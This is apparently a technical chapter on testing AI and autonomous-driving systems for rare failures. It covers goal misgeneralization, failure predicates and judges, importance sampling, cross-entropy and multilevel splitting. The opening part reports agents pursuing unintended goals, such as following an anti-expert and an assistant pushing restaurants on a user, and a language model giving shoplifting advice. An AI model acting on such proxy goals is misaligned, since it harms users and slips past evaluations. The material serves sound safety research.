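*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned by trial and error to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world. The simulator picked a random order for the spheres at the start of each episode. The agent gained reward for visiting the correct next sphere, lost reward for visiting a wrong one, and could observe the reward it had just received. During training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the correct order alongside the agent, and sometimes vanished partway through. The agent received no reward for following the bot, though it was also trained to predict the bot's position. It learned to follow the bot, remember the order, and continue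 alone after the bot disappeared. With an expert to copy, it typically got the order right on its first attempt.

The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always goes to a wrong sphere next. They ran 100 episodes in worlds 32 metres square with five spheres each. The agent still found its way around obstacles skilfully, but it kept following the anti-expert and collecting penalties, and it scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. A sensible agent would have followed the anti-expert at first, noticed the penalties and started exploring to find the right order.

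If a tester had counted only collisions and getting stuck as failures, they would have recorded none in those episodes, because the agent went round the obstacles and kept moving. By the rule of three, 100 episodes without a failure give an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate. A million such episodes would lower the bound to 3 in a million, although the agent would still be visiting the spheres in the wrong order.

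A tester who counted only accidents and stuck agents would flag the agent whose view Shah and colleagues turned upside down, but would pass the more harmful agent that followed the anti-expert. The upside-down agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends an episode with a reward of 0 or 1, while the agent that followed the anti-expert ended far below zero.

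Shah and colleagues call the anti-expert case goal misgeneralization. Under their definition, the agent still has the capabilities to achieve the intended goal in the new situation, but its behaviour fits some other goal. Following the partner and visiting the spheres in the correct order led to the same behaviour in training, and the agent learned to follow its partner. The definition concerns only behaviour, so the agent need not represent a goal internally or want anything. The agent with the upside-down view shows capability misgeneralization instead, because its skills no longer work. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco and colleagues (2022) illustrate goal misgeneralization with an agent that still avoids obstacles but goes to the wrong place. They demonstrated this in a video game, where an agent trained to collect a coin ran to the end of the level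 instead.

The reason more testing doesn't help is easy to write down. Let $A$ be the set of runs that the predicate counts, and $B$ the set of runs that the people relying on the system would call failures. Then

$$P_0(B) = P_0(A) + P_0(B \setminus A) - P_0(A \setminus B),$$

where $B \setminus A$ contains the failures that the predicate misses and $A \setminus B$ the false alarms. Direct Monte Carlo and all the faster sampling methods estimate $P_0(A)$. More runs, or better-chosen ones, narrow the interval around $P_0(A)$ and provide no information about the other two terms. If an agent pursues the wrong goal without causing an accident, all of those runs belong to $B \setminus A$, and the estimate can be zero with a very tight interval.

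A graded score can make failures that the definition leaves uncounted even harder to notice. A sampler that searches for low times to collision shifts towards scenarios with heavy traffic and aggressive drivers. A car that drives smoothly to the wrong destination has an ordinary time to collision, so engineers reviewing the sampled runs would probably see fewer of these cases than in a random sample.

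*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of how its actions change the world. A more accurate model would make the agent's mistakes rarer, but if the agent is planning towards the wrong goal, it would also reach that goal more reliably. If failure is defined as a collision, the failure rate could therefore fall from one version to the next while the agent's behaviour got worse.

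This argument applies only to runs that end without a counted event. If pursuing the proxy leads the agent into a wall, a collision predicate will count the run as a failure.

It is not yet known how often goal misgeneralization happens in practice. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce it, so those examples are weak evidence about its frequency. The anti-expert case is better evidence because they came across it in an agent that other DeepMind researchers had built to study learning by imitation.

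### Checking for the intended goal

The obvious remedy is to count a run as a failure whenever the agent didn't do what its designers intended. This is simple for the coloured spheres, because the simulator stores the correct order. For most useful tasks, someone has to either judge each run or turn the intention into a rule that a computer can check.

A tester writing the rule has to anticipate situations in which a proxy for the intended goal is met but the goal itself is not. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a woman's social life, and that always booked restaurants because she always wanted them. During the pandemic she asks for a video call, and the assistant tries to persuade her to go to a restaurant. A tester in 2019 might well have written the rule "the meeting takes place and everyone attends", which the restaurant booking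 satisfies. The better rule, "the meeting takes place where she prefers", seems obvious only after someone has thought of a situation in which her preferences change. The training data didn't distinguish booking restaurants from following her preferences, and a tester drawing on the same experience could easily write a rule that doesn't distinguish them either.

A judge, either a person or a language model, can look at the whole run and may notice problems that nobody listed in advance, but will also make mistakes. Suppose the agent fails once in 100,000 runs, and the judge catches every real failure but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 good runs. In a million runs, the judge flags 10 real failures and about 1,000 good runs. The estimated failure rate is 1,010 per million, about 100 times too high, and only 1% of the flagged runs are real failures. The estimate also looks precise, because 1,010 flagged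 runs give a relative standard error of about 3%, but the 95% confidence interval of roughly 950 to 1,070 per million excludes the true rate of 10.

Subtracting the judge's false-alarm rate would correct the estimate, but getting the failure rate within 10% requires knowing the false-alarm rate to within about 1 in a million. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 that precisely takes about a billion correctly labelled good runs. With a perfect judge, direct Monte Carlo would need only 10 million runs for the same precision. Importance sampling doesn't remove the error, because even with correct weights it estimates how often the judge would flag a run under the operating distribution, which includes false alarms.

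Having a careful reviewer recheck only the 1,010 flagged runs takes much less work and finds the 10 real failures. This removes the false alarms but doesn't recover failures the judge missed. If the judge catches only half of the 10 failures, the reviewer finds 5, and the estimate is half the true rate. The other 5 are among nearly a million runs that nobody rechecked, and finding one takes about 200,000 reviews on average. Misses can also be systematic. A judge who assumes that following the partner is the task will approve every episode with the anti-expert, however many there are.

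Physical predicates are appealing largely because of these numbers. The simulator tracks the exact positions of both aircraft, so a tester who counts near mid-air collisions has practically no false alarms and can measure rates of 1 in a million or lower.

### Using reward or task completion

In reinforcement learning, testers may be able to define failure using the reward the designers have already written down. In the anti-expert experiment, the reward was correct and the simulator calculated it exactly, so a tester who counted every episode with a negative total reward as a failure would have caught the problem almost immediately. A correct reward is a good failure predicate whenever the tester can compute it in the test simulator and the simulator produces situations in which the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behaviour.

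The tester still has to choose a threshold for failure, and the right one isn't always obvious. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a small grid world with monsters, where shields protect the agent but earn no reward. Monsters were almost always present during the 25-step training episodes, so collecting shields made sense. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. It still picked up apples, but fewer than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. The tester would need that better-trained agent for comparison, because nothing in a single run identifies the behavior as a failure.

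Task completion is a crude test because an agent can complete a task while pursuing the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten examples in which it asked for the values of two unknown variables and then calculated an expression. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" and, after the user replied, gave the correct answer of 8. A tester who checked only the final answer would have recorded a success, even though the model behaved as though its goal was to ask at least one question before answering.

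Reward also fails as a predicate when the reward itself is wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that designers can specify a goal badly and the agent can then misgeneralize it as well. Shah and colleagues discuss a possible case in InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Asked how to steal from a grocery shop without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. It may have learned from harmless questions to give informative answers and then done the same for a harmful one, which would be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have preferred the advice to a refusal. In that case, a tester who used those ratings as the predicate would have counted the answer as a success. Shah and colleagues couldn't determine which explanation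 was right, and *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, predicts that such cases will get harder to classify as systems become more complicated.

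## Importance sampling and the cross-entropy method

Once the tester has chosen the operating distribution and the failure predicate, the failure rate $p$ is well defined, and the remaining problem is the number of runs needed to estimate it. When failures are rare, nearly all direct Monte Carlo runs end without one. Importance sampling draws runs from an altered distribution in which failures are common, then reweights the observed failures to correct for the change.

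### Weighting each failure

Let $p_0(x)$ be the density of the simulator parameters $x$ under the operating distribution, and $q(x)$ their density under the altered one, the proposal distribution. The failure rate is the integral of $p_0$ over all the failing values of $x$. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ leaves it unchanged:

$$p = \int \mathbf{1}\{f(x)\le\gamma\}\,p_0(x)\,dx = \int \mathbf{1}\{f(x)\le\gamma\}\,\frac{p_0(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx.$$

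The right-hand side is an average over draws from $q$. So the tester draws $N$ runs from the proposal, counts each failure as $w(x) = p_0(x)/q(x)$ failures instead of one, and divides the total by $N$:

$$\hat p_q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(X_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X_i)\le\gamma\}, \qquad X_i \sim q.$$

The ratio $w$ is the importance weight. If the proposal makes some situation 50 times as common as it is in real use, each failure in that situation counts as a fiftieth of a failure. Reweighting old runs for a new operating distribution uses the same formula, but the proposal is then whatever distribution produced those runs.

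The estimate's expected value is exactly $p$, provided that $q$ is positive wherever $p_0$ is positive and the run can fail. If the proposal never produces some failing situation, weighting cannot correct for the omission. The proposal may leave out situations that cannot lead to failure, but a tester rarely knows which those are, so it is safer to keep $q$ positive wherever $p_0$ is.

The condition guarantees the right average and says nothing about the scatter. The relative error is

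$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}_q\big[w(X)^2\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X)\le\gamma\}\big]}{p^2}-1}.$$

In direct Monte Carlo, every weight is 1, so the expectation is $p$ and the formula reduces to the usual $1/\sqrt{Np}$. Another proposal lowers the error only if it makes this expectation smaller than $p$.

The best possible proposal draws only failing runs, in proportion to how often they occur in real use:

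$$q^*(x) = \frac{\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\le\gamma\}\,p_0(x)}{p}.$$

Every draw from $q^*$ fails and has weight $p$, so a single run would give the exact answer. Statisticians call $q^*$ the zero-variance proposal. It cannot be used directly because its formula contains $p$, the number the tester is trying to find, but it is a useful target because a proposal that resembles it has nearly equal weights.

### A worked example

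Take again the system with one standard normal input that fails whenever the input exceeds 4. Its failure rate is 3.2 in 100,000, and direct Monte Carlo needs about 3 million runs for a relative error of 10%. As the proposal, use a normal distribution with the same standard deviation of 1 but a mean of 4. Half of all runs now fail. Dividing one normal density by the other gives the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-4)^2/2}} = e^{8-4x},$$

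so a failure at 4 counts as about 1/3,000 of a failure and one at 5 as about 1/163,000.

The average squared weight is exactly $e^{16}$ times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 8, which comes to $5.5\times10^{-9}$. Since $p^2$ is $1.0\times10^{-9}$, the relative error is $\sqrt{4.5/N}$, and 450 runs reduce it to 10%. Direct Monte Carlo needs about 7,000 times as many runs.

The same formula works for any other mean, and the results show that a proposal can go too far.

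| Mean of the proposal | Share of runs that fail | Runs for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (direct Monte Carlo) | 0.003% | about 3 million |
| 2 | 2.3% | 5,300 |
| 4 | 50% | 450 |
| 6 | 97.7% | 3,200 |
| 8 | 99.997% | 1.1 million |

When the proposal has a mean of 8, almost every run fails, yet the method is barely better than direct Monte Carlo. Most real failures are marginal, with 89% of the failure probability between 4 and 4.5. The proposal lands in that range about twice in 10,000 draws, so a test of 450 runs would usually miss it and give an estimate far below the true rate. Seeing many failures guarantees a good estimate in direct Monte Carlo, but Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) prove in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that it does not in importance sampling.

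The example also shows how much breaking the condition on $q$ can bias the estimate. A proposal confined to values between 4 and 5 never produces a failure above 5, and such failures make up 0.9% of the total failure probability, so the estimate would be 0.9% too low on average. With a proposal confined to values above 4.5, it would be 89% too low on average.

### The cross-entropy method

In the example it was easy to see where the failures were, but someone testing a car in traffic doesn't know this and has to learn a proposal distribution from the runs. The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein introduced, does this by starting from ordinary runs and moving towards the failures in stages.

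The tester first picks a family of distributions $q_\theta$, such as normal distributions with an adjustable mean, and looks for the member closest to the zero-variance proposal $q^*$. The tester again measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of $\ln(q^*/q_\theta)$ over draws from $q^*$. Only the $q_\theta$ term depends on $\theta$, so minimising the divergence means maximising the average of $\ln q_\theta$ over real-world failures. The unknown $p$ enters this average only as a constant factor and doesn't affect the best $\theta$, so the tester can find the closest member without knowing $p$.

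The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Start with the operating distribution as the proposal.
2. Draw a batch of runs from the current proposal and compute each run's safety score.
3. Sort the runs by score and find the score $\gamma_k$ that separates the worst share $\rho$, say 10%, from the rest. This is a temporary failure threshold. If it is already beyond the real threshold $\gamma$, use $\gamma$.
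4. Refit the proposal to the runs below the temporary threshold by weighted maximum likelihood:
$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{i:\,f(X_i)\le\gamma_k} w(X_i)\,\ln q_\theta(X_i).$$
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the temporary threshold has reached the real one or the budget for learning has run out.
6. Draw a new batch from the final proposal and compute the importance-sampling estimate.

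For a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation, step 4 sets the new mean to the weighted average of the selected runs. In the worked example, with $\rho$ at 10% and very large batches, the worst tenth of ordinary draws lies above 1.28 and averages 1.76, so the first round moves the mean to 1.76. In the second round, the worst tenth lies above 3.04 and its weighted average is 3.32, which becomes the new mean. In the third, the worst tenth lies above 4.60, past the real threshold of 4, so the method uses 4 and moves the mean to 4.23. A proposal with that mean also needs about 450 runs. With 1,000 runs in each of the three rounds, the whole procedure takes about 3,450 runs, some 900 times fewer than direct Monte Carlo.

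The weights in step 4 are easy to overlook, but they keep the mean near the failures that are likely in real use. Without them, each refit would move the mean to the plain average of the failing runs. That average always lies above the current mean, because the refit leaves out the low draws, so the mean would keep climbing towards the useless proposals at the bottom of the table.

### Cars cutting in

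Zhao and colleagues applied the method to their model of lane changes, in which a human driver cuts in front of an automated car. Their simulated car had adaptive cruise control, plus emergency braking modelled on a 2011 Volvo V60. They used exponential proposals for the time to collision and the gap, and adjusted the means with the cross-entropy method separately for low, medium and high speeds.

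They counted crashes, moderate-to-fatal injuries, and conflicts, in which the automated car enters a zone from 4 feet ahead of the other car's bumper to 30 feet behind it. The learned proposal differed by event. For conflicts, it mostly shortened the gaps, since the gap defines a conflict. For crashes, it barely changed the gaps and instead shortened the times to collision, because the emergency brake reacts to time to collision.

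To estimate the conflict rate within 20% at 80% confidence, importance sampling needed 364 simulated lane changes and direct Monte Carlo needed 5,900, about 16 times as many. The 364 excludes the runs used to fit the proposal distribution, which were ten rounds of at least 100 lane changes each. Including those runs, direct Monte Carlo needed at most about four times as many lane changes.

The headline figure in the paper is much larger, an acceleration of 2,000 to 20,000 times. It compares miles instead of runs.

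| Event | Miles of ordinary driving | Simulated miles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
| Injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

Most of this ratio comes from skipping the uneventful driving between lane changes. The recorded cars met a closing lane change every 7.64 miles, while each simulated conflict test covered only about 70 metres. That difference gives a factor of 170, which a direct simulation of lane changes would also achieve. Importance sampling supplies the remaining factor of 16. For crashes, its factor is probably larger, perhaps 70 if each run covered a similar distance. Zhao and colleagues report that the technique generally does better when the event is rarer.

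Sarkar and Czarnecki tried a different proposal on cut-ins. They sorted drivers into eight categories according to whether the driver cares about distance, time to collision and speed, then searched for the category and settings that most often led to dangerous events. They report lower variance than cross-entropy sampling and a 33% speed-up. Their proposal can also be described in words, such as "cuts in fast, close and with little time to spare", which an engineer can use more easily than the mean of an exponential distribution. But their system has only two inputs, the other car's speed and its distance, so the result doesn't show how well either approach works with many inputs.

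### Six vehicles and 404 driver weights

O'Kelly and colleagues applied the cross-entropy method to a much larger problem, the highway with one self-driving car and five others, where 404 of the simulator parameters are neural-network weights that shape the other drivers' behaviour. They first tested driving software that used lidar (a laser range sensor) and no camera. They used $\rho = 0.01$ and 100 rounds of 5,000 runs, and smoothed each refit by mixing in 20% of the previous proposal. At the end they kept the proposal from the round with the lowest 1% quantile of time to collision, which worked better than keeping the last one. They then drew 100,000 runs for the estimate.

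The learned proposal changes traffic in ways that make sense. It boxes in the self-driving car with other vehicles, makes the cars behind it 20% faster, and changes the driver weights so that drivers switch lanes and brake hard more often. Across all the experiments, it produced 2 to 20 times as many rare events as direct Monte Carlo.

The estimates below are in failures per million runs, with their standard errors.

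| Threshold on time to collision | Direct, 1.3 million runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs | Direct, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 20 ± 14.1 |
| 0.15 | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 66.1 ± 15 | 100 ± 31.6 |
| 0.19 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

At the strictest threshold, where the failure rate is near 1 in 100,000, the cross-entropy estimate agrees with the long direct test within their errors, and its standard error is about a third smaller than that of a direct test of equal length. At a threshold of 0.20, where failures are over 100 times more common, its standard error is no smaller than that of the equal-length direct test.

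Including the 100 learning rounds of 5,000 runs each, the cross-entropy estimate took 600,000 runs. A direct test of that size, at 12.4 failures per million, would have a standard error of about 4.5 per million, half that of the cross-entropy estimate. For this software at this failure rate, the tester would have done better with direct Monte Carlo.

The method did need fewer runs than direct testing on a second driving program, which steers from camera images and takes about 15 times as long to simulate. O'Kelly and colleagues reused the settings tuned on the first program, cut the learning to 20 rounds of 1,000 runs, and then used 50,000 runs for the estimate. At a threshold of 0.22 they obtained 59 ± 18 failures per million. If 59 is about right, a direct test would need about 177,000 runs to match that error, compared with 70,000 in all for cross-entropy.

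The cross-entropy estimate is lower than the direct one at three of the four thresholds in the table, and at all four for the camera-based program. In two of these cases the gap is about 2.5 times the combined standard error. The thresholds probably share the same runs, so this is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. The pattern is still a little worrying because importance sampling usually errs low, either when the sample misses a few rare, heavily weighted runs or when the proposal undersamples some kind of failure.

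### Why weights degenerate

O'Kelly and colleagues report a 2- to 20-fold gain, much smaller than the 7,000-fold gain in the worked example. The difference is mainly due to the number of parameters.

When a run has many independent parameters, its weight is a product with one factor for each. Suppose a system fails as in the worked example but also has 404 other standard normal parameters that have no effect on failure, and the proposal shifts each of them by a tenth of a standard deviation. The average of the estimate doesn't change, but each needless shift multiplies the average squared weight by $e^{0.01}$, so all 404 multiply it by $e^{4.04}$, or about 57. The tester now needs about 31,000 runs instead of 450. If the shifts are a fifth of a standard deviation, the factor is about 10 million and the test takes 5.7 billion runs, far more than direct Monte Carlo needs. A few runs then carry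 nearly all the weight, which is called weight degeneracy.

A learning algorithm makes needless shifts of this size through noise alone. The worst 1% of 5,000 runs is 50 runs, and the average of 50 draws from a standard normal distribution is typically off by 0.14. Across 404 such averages, the squared errors add up to about 8, which multiplies the average squared weight by roughly 3,000.

O'Kelly and colleagues limited this problem by restricting the proposal. They let the mean of each driver weight move by at most 0.01, left the covariance of the driver weights unchanged, and calculated the importance weights on a logarithmic scale. The restrictions also keep the proposal from moving far towards the failures. For the starting positions, angles and speeds, they allowed any Beta distribution with both parameters between 1.5 and 7, which may have been too wide a range. The operating distribution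 for these variables is Beta(2,2). If either parameter of the proposal is 4 or more, the proposal falls to zero so much faster than the operating distribution at one edge of the interval that the variance of the estimate is infinite, provided that runs starting near that edge can fail.

Refitting the covariance as well would be even harder. With 404 parameters, it has 81,810 separate entries. *Large deviation theory-based adaptive importance sampling for rare events in high dimensions* (2022) lists the number of samples needed to estimate the mean and covariance among the main obstacles to the cross-entropy method. According to *Improvement of the cross-entropy method in high dimension for failure probability estimation* (2020), the refit fails once one run has almost all the weight, because the weighted covariance of the batch is then close to zero and the next proposal covers only a tiny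 region around that run.

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, in a fairly general setting, an estimate takes about $e^{D}$ runs, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution the tester would ideally sample and the one actually used. For failure rates, the ideal distribution is $q^*$. In the worked example, $e^D$ is about 32,000 for direct Monte Carlo and 4.3 for the proposal with mean 4. The estimate begins to be usable at around these numbers of runs, and a relative error of 10% takes about 100 times as many in each case.

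Because the divergence is in an exponent, small errors in the proposal can greatly increase the number of samples needed. Suppose failure depends on one direction in a space of many normal parameters, and the proposal shifts its mean 30 degrees away from that direction. A formula that Beh and colleagues derive implies that $e^D$ rises by a factor of about 9 when the failure threshold is 4 standard deviations out, and more than 100 when it is 6. The method therefore has to learn the direction more accurately when failures are rarer.

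### Disturbances as an opponent's moves

Long runs cause the same problem, because every time step adds a disturbance and therefore another factor to the weight. Over 20 steps, a needless shift of 0.2 standard deviations at each step multiplies the average squared weight by 2.2. Over 1,000 steps, the length of a full run for the simulated humanoid, the same shift multiplies it by $e^{40}$.

Much of this waste comes from disturbing the system at the wrong moments. A gust of wind matters mostly when an aircraft is close to another, but a fixed proposal makes gusts stronger all the time. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) let the proposal depend on the current state of the simulation. They treat the disturbances as the moves of an opponent of the system under test, which makes learning a proposal a reinforcement-learning problem.

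Write $\pi(a\mid s)$ for the probability of disturbance $a$ in state $s$ under the operating distribution, and $q_\theta(a\mid s)$ for its probability under the proposal. The weight of a whole run is

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_{t-1})}{q_\theta(a_t\mid s_{t-1})}.$$

The simulator's transition probabilities appear in both densities and cancel in their ratio, so the tester doesn't need to know them. This helps because most simulators can generate a next state but cannot compute how likely it was.

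The ideal opponent has a simple form if the disturbances account for all the randomness. Let $V(s)$ be the probability that a run in state $s$ eventually fails, and $Q(s,a)$ the same probability once disturbance $a$ has happened. Then

$$q^*(a\mid s) = \pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}.$$

If the chance of failure is 1 in 1,000 now and would be 1 in 100 after a certain gust, the ideal opponent chooses that gust ten times as often as it occurs naturally. If a gust doesn't change the chance of failure, its frequency stays the same. Each step of a run drawn this way multiplies the weight by $V(s)/Q(s,a)$. Since $Q(s,a)$ equals $V$ at the next state, the factors cancel, leaving only $p$, the probability of failing from the start. Every run therefore has weight $p$, as in the zero-variance proposal.

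Corso and colleagues built two algorithms on this. A policy-gradient version adjusts a neural-network proposal directly, using whole runs weighted as in the cross-entropy method. A value-based version first learns $Q$, in effect a predictor of failure, and derives the proposal from it. Both can train several proposals at once and assign each run to the proposal most likely to have produced it, so different proposals can specialise in different failure modes.

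Corso and colleagues tested both methods on a controller that balances a pendulum upright for 20 time steps while random torques disturb it. The pendulum can fall left or right. The controller's failure rate was 2.5 in 100,000 when the torques took one of five values, and 2.0 in 100,000 when they varied continuously. Each method had 50,000 runs, in which direct Monte Carlo would produce about one failure on average, and every test was repeated ten times. The table shows the average error as a share of the true rate.

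| Method | Discrete torques, 1 proposal | Discrete torques, 4 proposals | Continuous torques, 1 proposal | Continuous torques, 2 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Monte Carlo | 99% | – | 103% | – |
| Cross-entropy, same proposal in every state | 51% | 52% | 52% | 25% |
| Policy gradient | 22% | 11% | 51% | 10% |
| Value-based | 43% | 37% | 56% | 30% |

The policy-gradient version is clearly better than cross-entropy when it has several proposals. With a single proposal and continuous torques it does no better, because it tends to find only one of the two ways to fall, which makes its estimate about half the true rate. The best results may be as accurate as this experiment can measure, because the "true" rates come from 5 million direct runs with only about 100 to 130 failures and so have a relative error of 9% or 10%.

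The pendulum is a small problem, with only one disturbance per step. Corso and colleagues report that in early trials both algorithms failed when each step had many disturbances, and they suspect that simple normal proposals cannot represent the complicated distributions in that case. Letting the proposal depend on the state therefore helps with long runs, but problems with many parameters remain difficult.

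### The method in 2025 and 2026

In recent work, Beh and colleagues write that nobody seems to have examined how the best-fitting normal proposal behaves as $p$ goes to zero, even with a single input. They prove that $e^D$ for this proposal stays bounded as failures become rarer if the failures lie beyond a flat boundary, as they do when a weighted sum of normal inputs must not exceed a limit. Direct Monte Carlo, by contrast, needs many more than $1/p$ runs. It is not known whether the bound holds for failure regions of other shapes, and real failure regions seldom have flat boundaries.

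Their second result is that the cross-entropy method ends up with a very narrow proposal if it refits the spread of the normal distribution as well as its mean. In the worked example, the best fit has a mean of 4.23 and a standard deviation of 0.22. The variance of its estimate is infinite, even though its $e^D$ of 1.5 looks excellent. The proposal draws a value as high as 5.5 perhaps once in 500 million runs, but that run would count as two whole failures, whereas a typical failing run counts as about one thirty-thousandth of a failure. Beh and colleagues conjecture that direct Monte Carlo may converge faster than this proposal once there are enough runs for both to work. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains why the divergence can be small when the variance is infinite. The variance squares the weights, so rare, very large weights dominate it, whereas the divergence averages their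 logarithms, so those weights barely affect it.

A tester can guard against infinite variance by limiting how narrow the proposal gets. In the worked example, the variance is finite as long as the proposal's standard deviation stays above 0.71. A tester can also draw a fixed share of the runs from the operating distribution. If that share is a tenth, no weight can exceed 10, and the estimate never needs more than about ten times as many runs as direct Monte Carlo. Corso and colleagues tried this on the pendulum and saw no improvement, probably because their proposals stayed close to the operating distribution. Drawing these runs is likely to make the estimate less efficient when the proposal would have worked well without them.

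*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) combines light-tailed and heavy-tailed distributions in one proposal, so that some runs explore far from the centre, and removes redundant components. On its test problems, this was more accurate and robust than the original method over a range of failure rates. The paper also reports that with many parameters, the heavy-tailed part loses its extra reach and behaves like the original distribution.

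Other researchers try to reduce the number of simulations needed to learn the proposal, which cancelled the advantage in the first highway test. Breaz, Munoz Zuniga and colleagues (2026), in *A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method*, replace most of the simulations in that stage with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the simulator's output from a limited number of runs. They use this model to find the few combinations of parameters that matter most, refit it using those combinations, and repeat. They report that this reduced the number of simulations needed for a precise estimate on test and industrial problems. The method relies on only a few combinations mattering, which they say is often true in practice, and a poor first model can bias all the later ones.

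## Multilevel splitting: reaching a rare failure in stages

Multilevel splitting avoids the weights used in importance sampling, which become unmanageable when a run has hundreds of parameters or time steps. It estimates how often a run gets part of the way to failure, then how often runs that get that far go further, and multiplies the estimates. Corso and colleagues trace the idea to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris on particles passing through matter. The version engineers use most is subset simulation. Both methods belong to a family that statisticians call sequential Monte Carlo.

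### A chain of less rare events

Choose a series of thresholds on the safety score, $\infty = L_0 > L_1 > \dots > L_K = \gamma$, that ends at the real failure threshold. A run can only score below $L_2$ if it also scores below $L_1$, so the failure rate is a product of conditional probabilities:

$$p = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P_0\big(f(X)\le L_k \,\big|\, f(X)\le L_{k-1}\big).$$

*Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) illustrates this with coin flips. Seventeen heads in a row come up about once in 131,000 attempts, but after any run of heads the next flip is still heads half the time.

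Ordinary runs are enough to estimate the probability of passing $L_1$. The later probabilities need runs that already score below the previous threshold, and the tester has no direct way to draw those. The adaptive algorithm produces them by copying and perturbing the runs it has:

1. Draw $N$ runs from the operating distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set the next threshold so that a fixed share of the runs, say the worst 10%, score below it. If that goes past $\gamma$, use $\gamma$.
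3. Record the share of runs below the threshold.
4. Discard the other runs and replace them with copies of randomly chosen survivors.
5. Change each copy's parameters slightly and simulate it again. If the new run still scores below the threshold, keep the change; otherwise undo it.
6. Go back to step 2. When the threshold reaches $\gamma$, multiply the recorded shares.

The changes in step 5 must not distort the distribution. If the parameters are standard normal, a suitable change is

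$$x' = \rho\,x + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;z,$$

where $z$ is a fresh standard normal draw and $\rho$ is a number just below 1. When $x$ is standard normal, so is $x'$. Undoing every change that takes a run back above the threshold confines the runs to the region below it and leaves their relative frequencies there intact. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples a distribution through a long series of small random moves. The runs left at the end are failures in roughly the proportions of real use, so they need no weights.

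In the earlier example, where a system fails when a standard normal input exceeds 4, the thresholds would fall at about 1.28, 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72. Of the inputs above 3.72, 32% exceed 4, so the failure rate is $0.1^4 \times 0.32$, or 3.2 in 100,000.

### What five stages cost

Suppose the failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and the tester reaches it in five stages, each with probability 0.1 and 1,000 runs. If the stages were independent, the squared relative errors would add up:

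$$\sum_{k=1}^{5}\frac{1-p_k}{p_k N} = 5\times\frac{0.9}{0.1\times 1{,}000} = 0.045.$$

The relative error is the square root, about 21%. Direct Monte Carlo needs about 2.2 million runs for the same precision. Splitting needs 4,600, because the 100 survivors of each stage carry over to the next, which then needs only 900 new runs.

Real tests have larger errors because the copies resemble their parents, so a thousand runs descended from 100 survivors contain less information than a thousand independent ones. If this tripled the variance of every stage after the first, the relative error would rise to 34%. Errors also pass from one stage to the next, since an unrepresentative set of survivors produces unrepresentative copies. If the errors of all five stages were also perfectly correlated, the relative error would be 75%. Direct Monte Carlo would still need 177,000 runs to reach the same error.

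The size of the changes in step 5 matters a lot. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) explains that very small and very large changes both make successive runs more alike, because small ones barely move a copy and the algorithm undoes most of the large ones. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) adjusts the size so that about 44% of changes are kept. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) instead describes a hybrid that replaces the chain of small moves inside each stage with importance sampling.

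Splitting's advantage over direct sampling grows as failures get rarer. According to *Rare Event Simulation*, the number of runs needed grows with $\ln(1/p)$ raised to a power between 2 and 3. Estimating the rate of a 1-in-a-million failure therefore takes 1.4 to 1.7 times as many runs as for a 1-in-100,000 failure, compared with ten times as many for direct sampling.

### A commercial driving system

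*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) used adaptive splitting on OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system. Each run put the car among five other vehicles on a simulated highway for up to 10 seconds. The simulator varied the starting positions and speeds, the other drivers' behaviour and the weather. A run failed if the time to collision dropped below 0.1 seconds.

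The experiment compared seven runs of the algorithm, each starting with 450 simulations, with direct tests that used the same amount of computation. The failure rate was about 1 in 10,000 simulations, or one per 1,250 miles, and at this threshold splitting had about a tenth of the variance of direct testing. For events more common than 1 in 1,000, direct Monte Carlo was better. The reference rate came from about 160,000 direct simulations, which would contain only about 16 failures, so its own relative error is about 25%.

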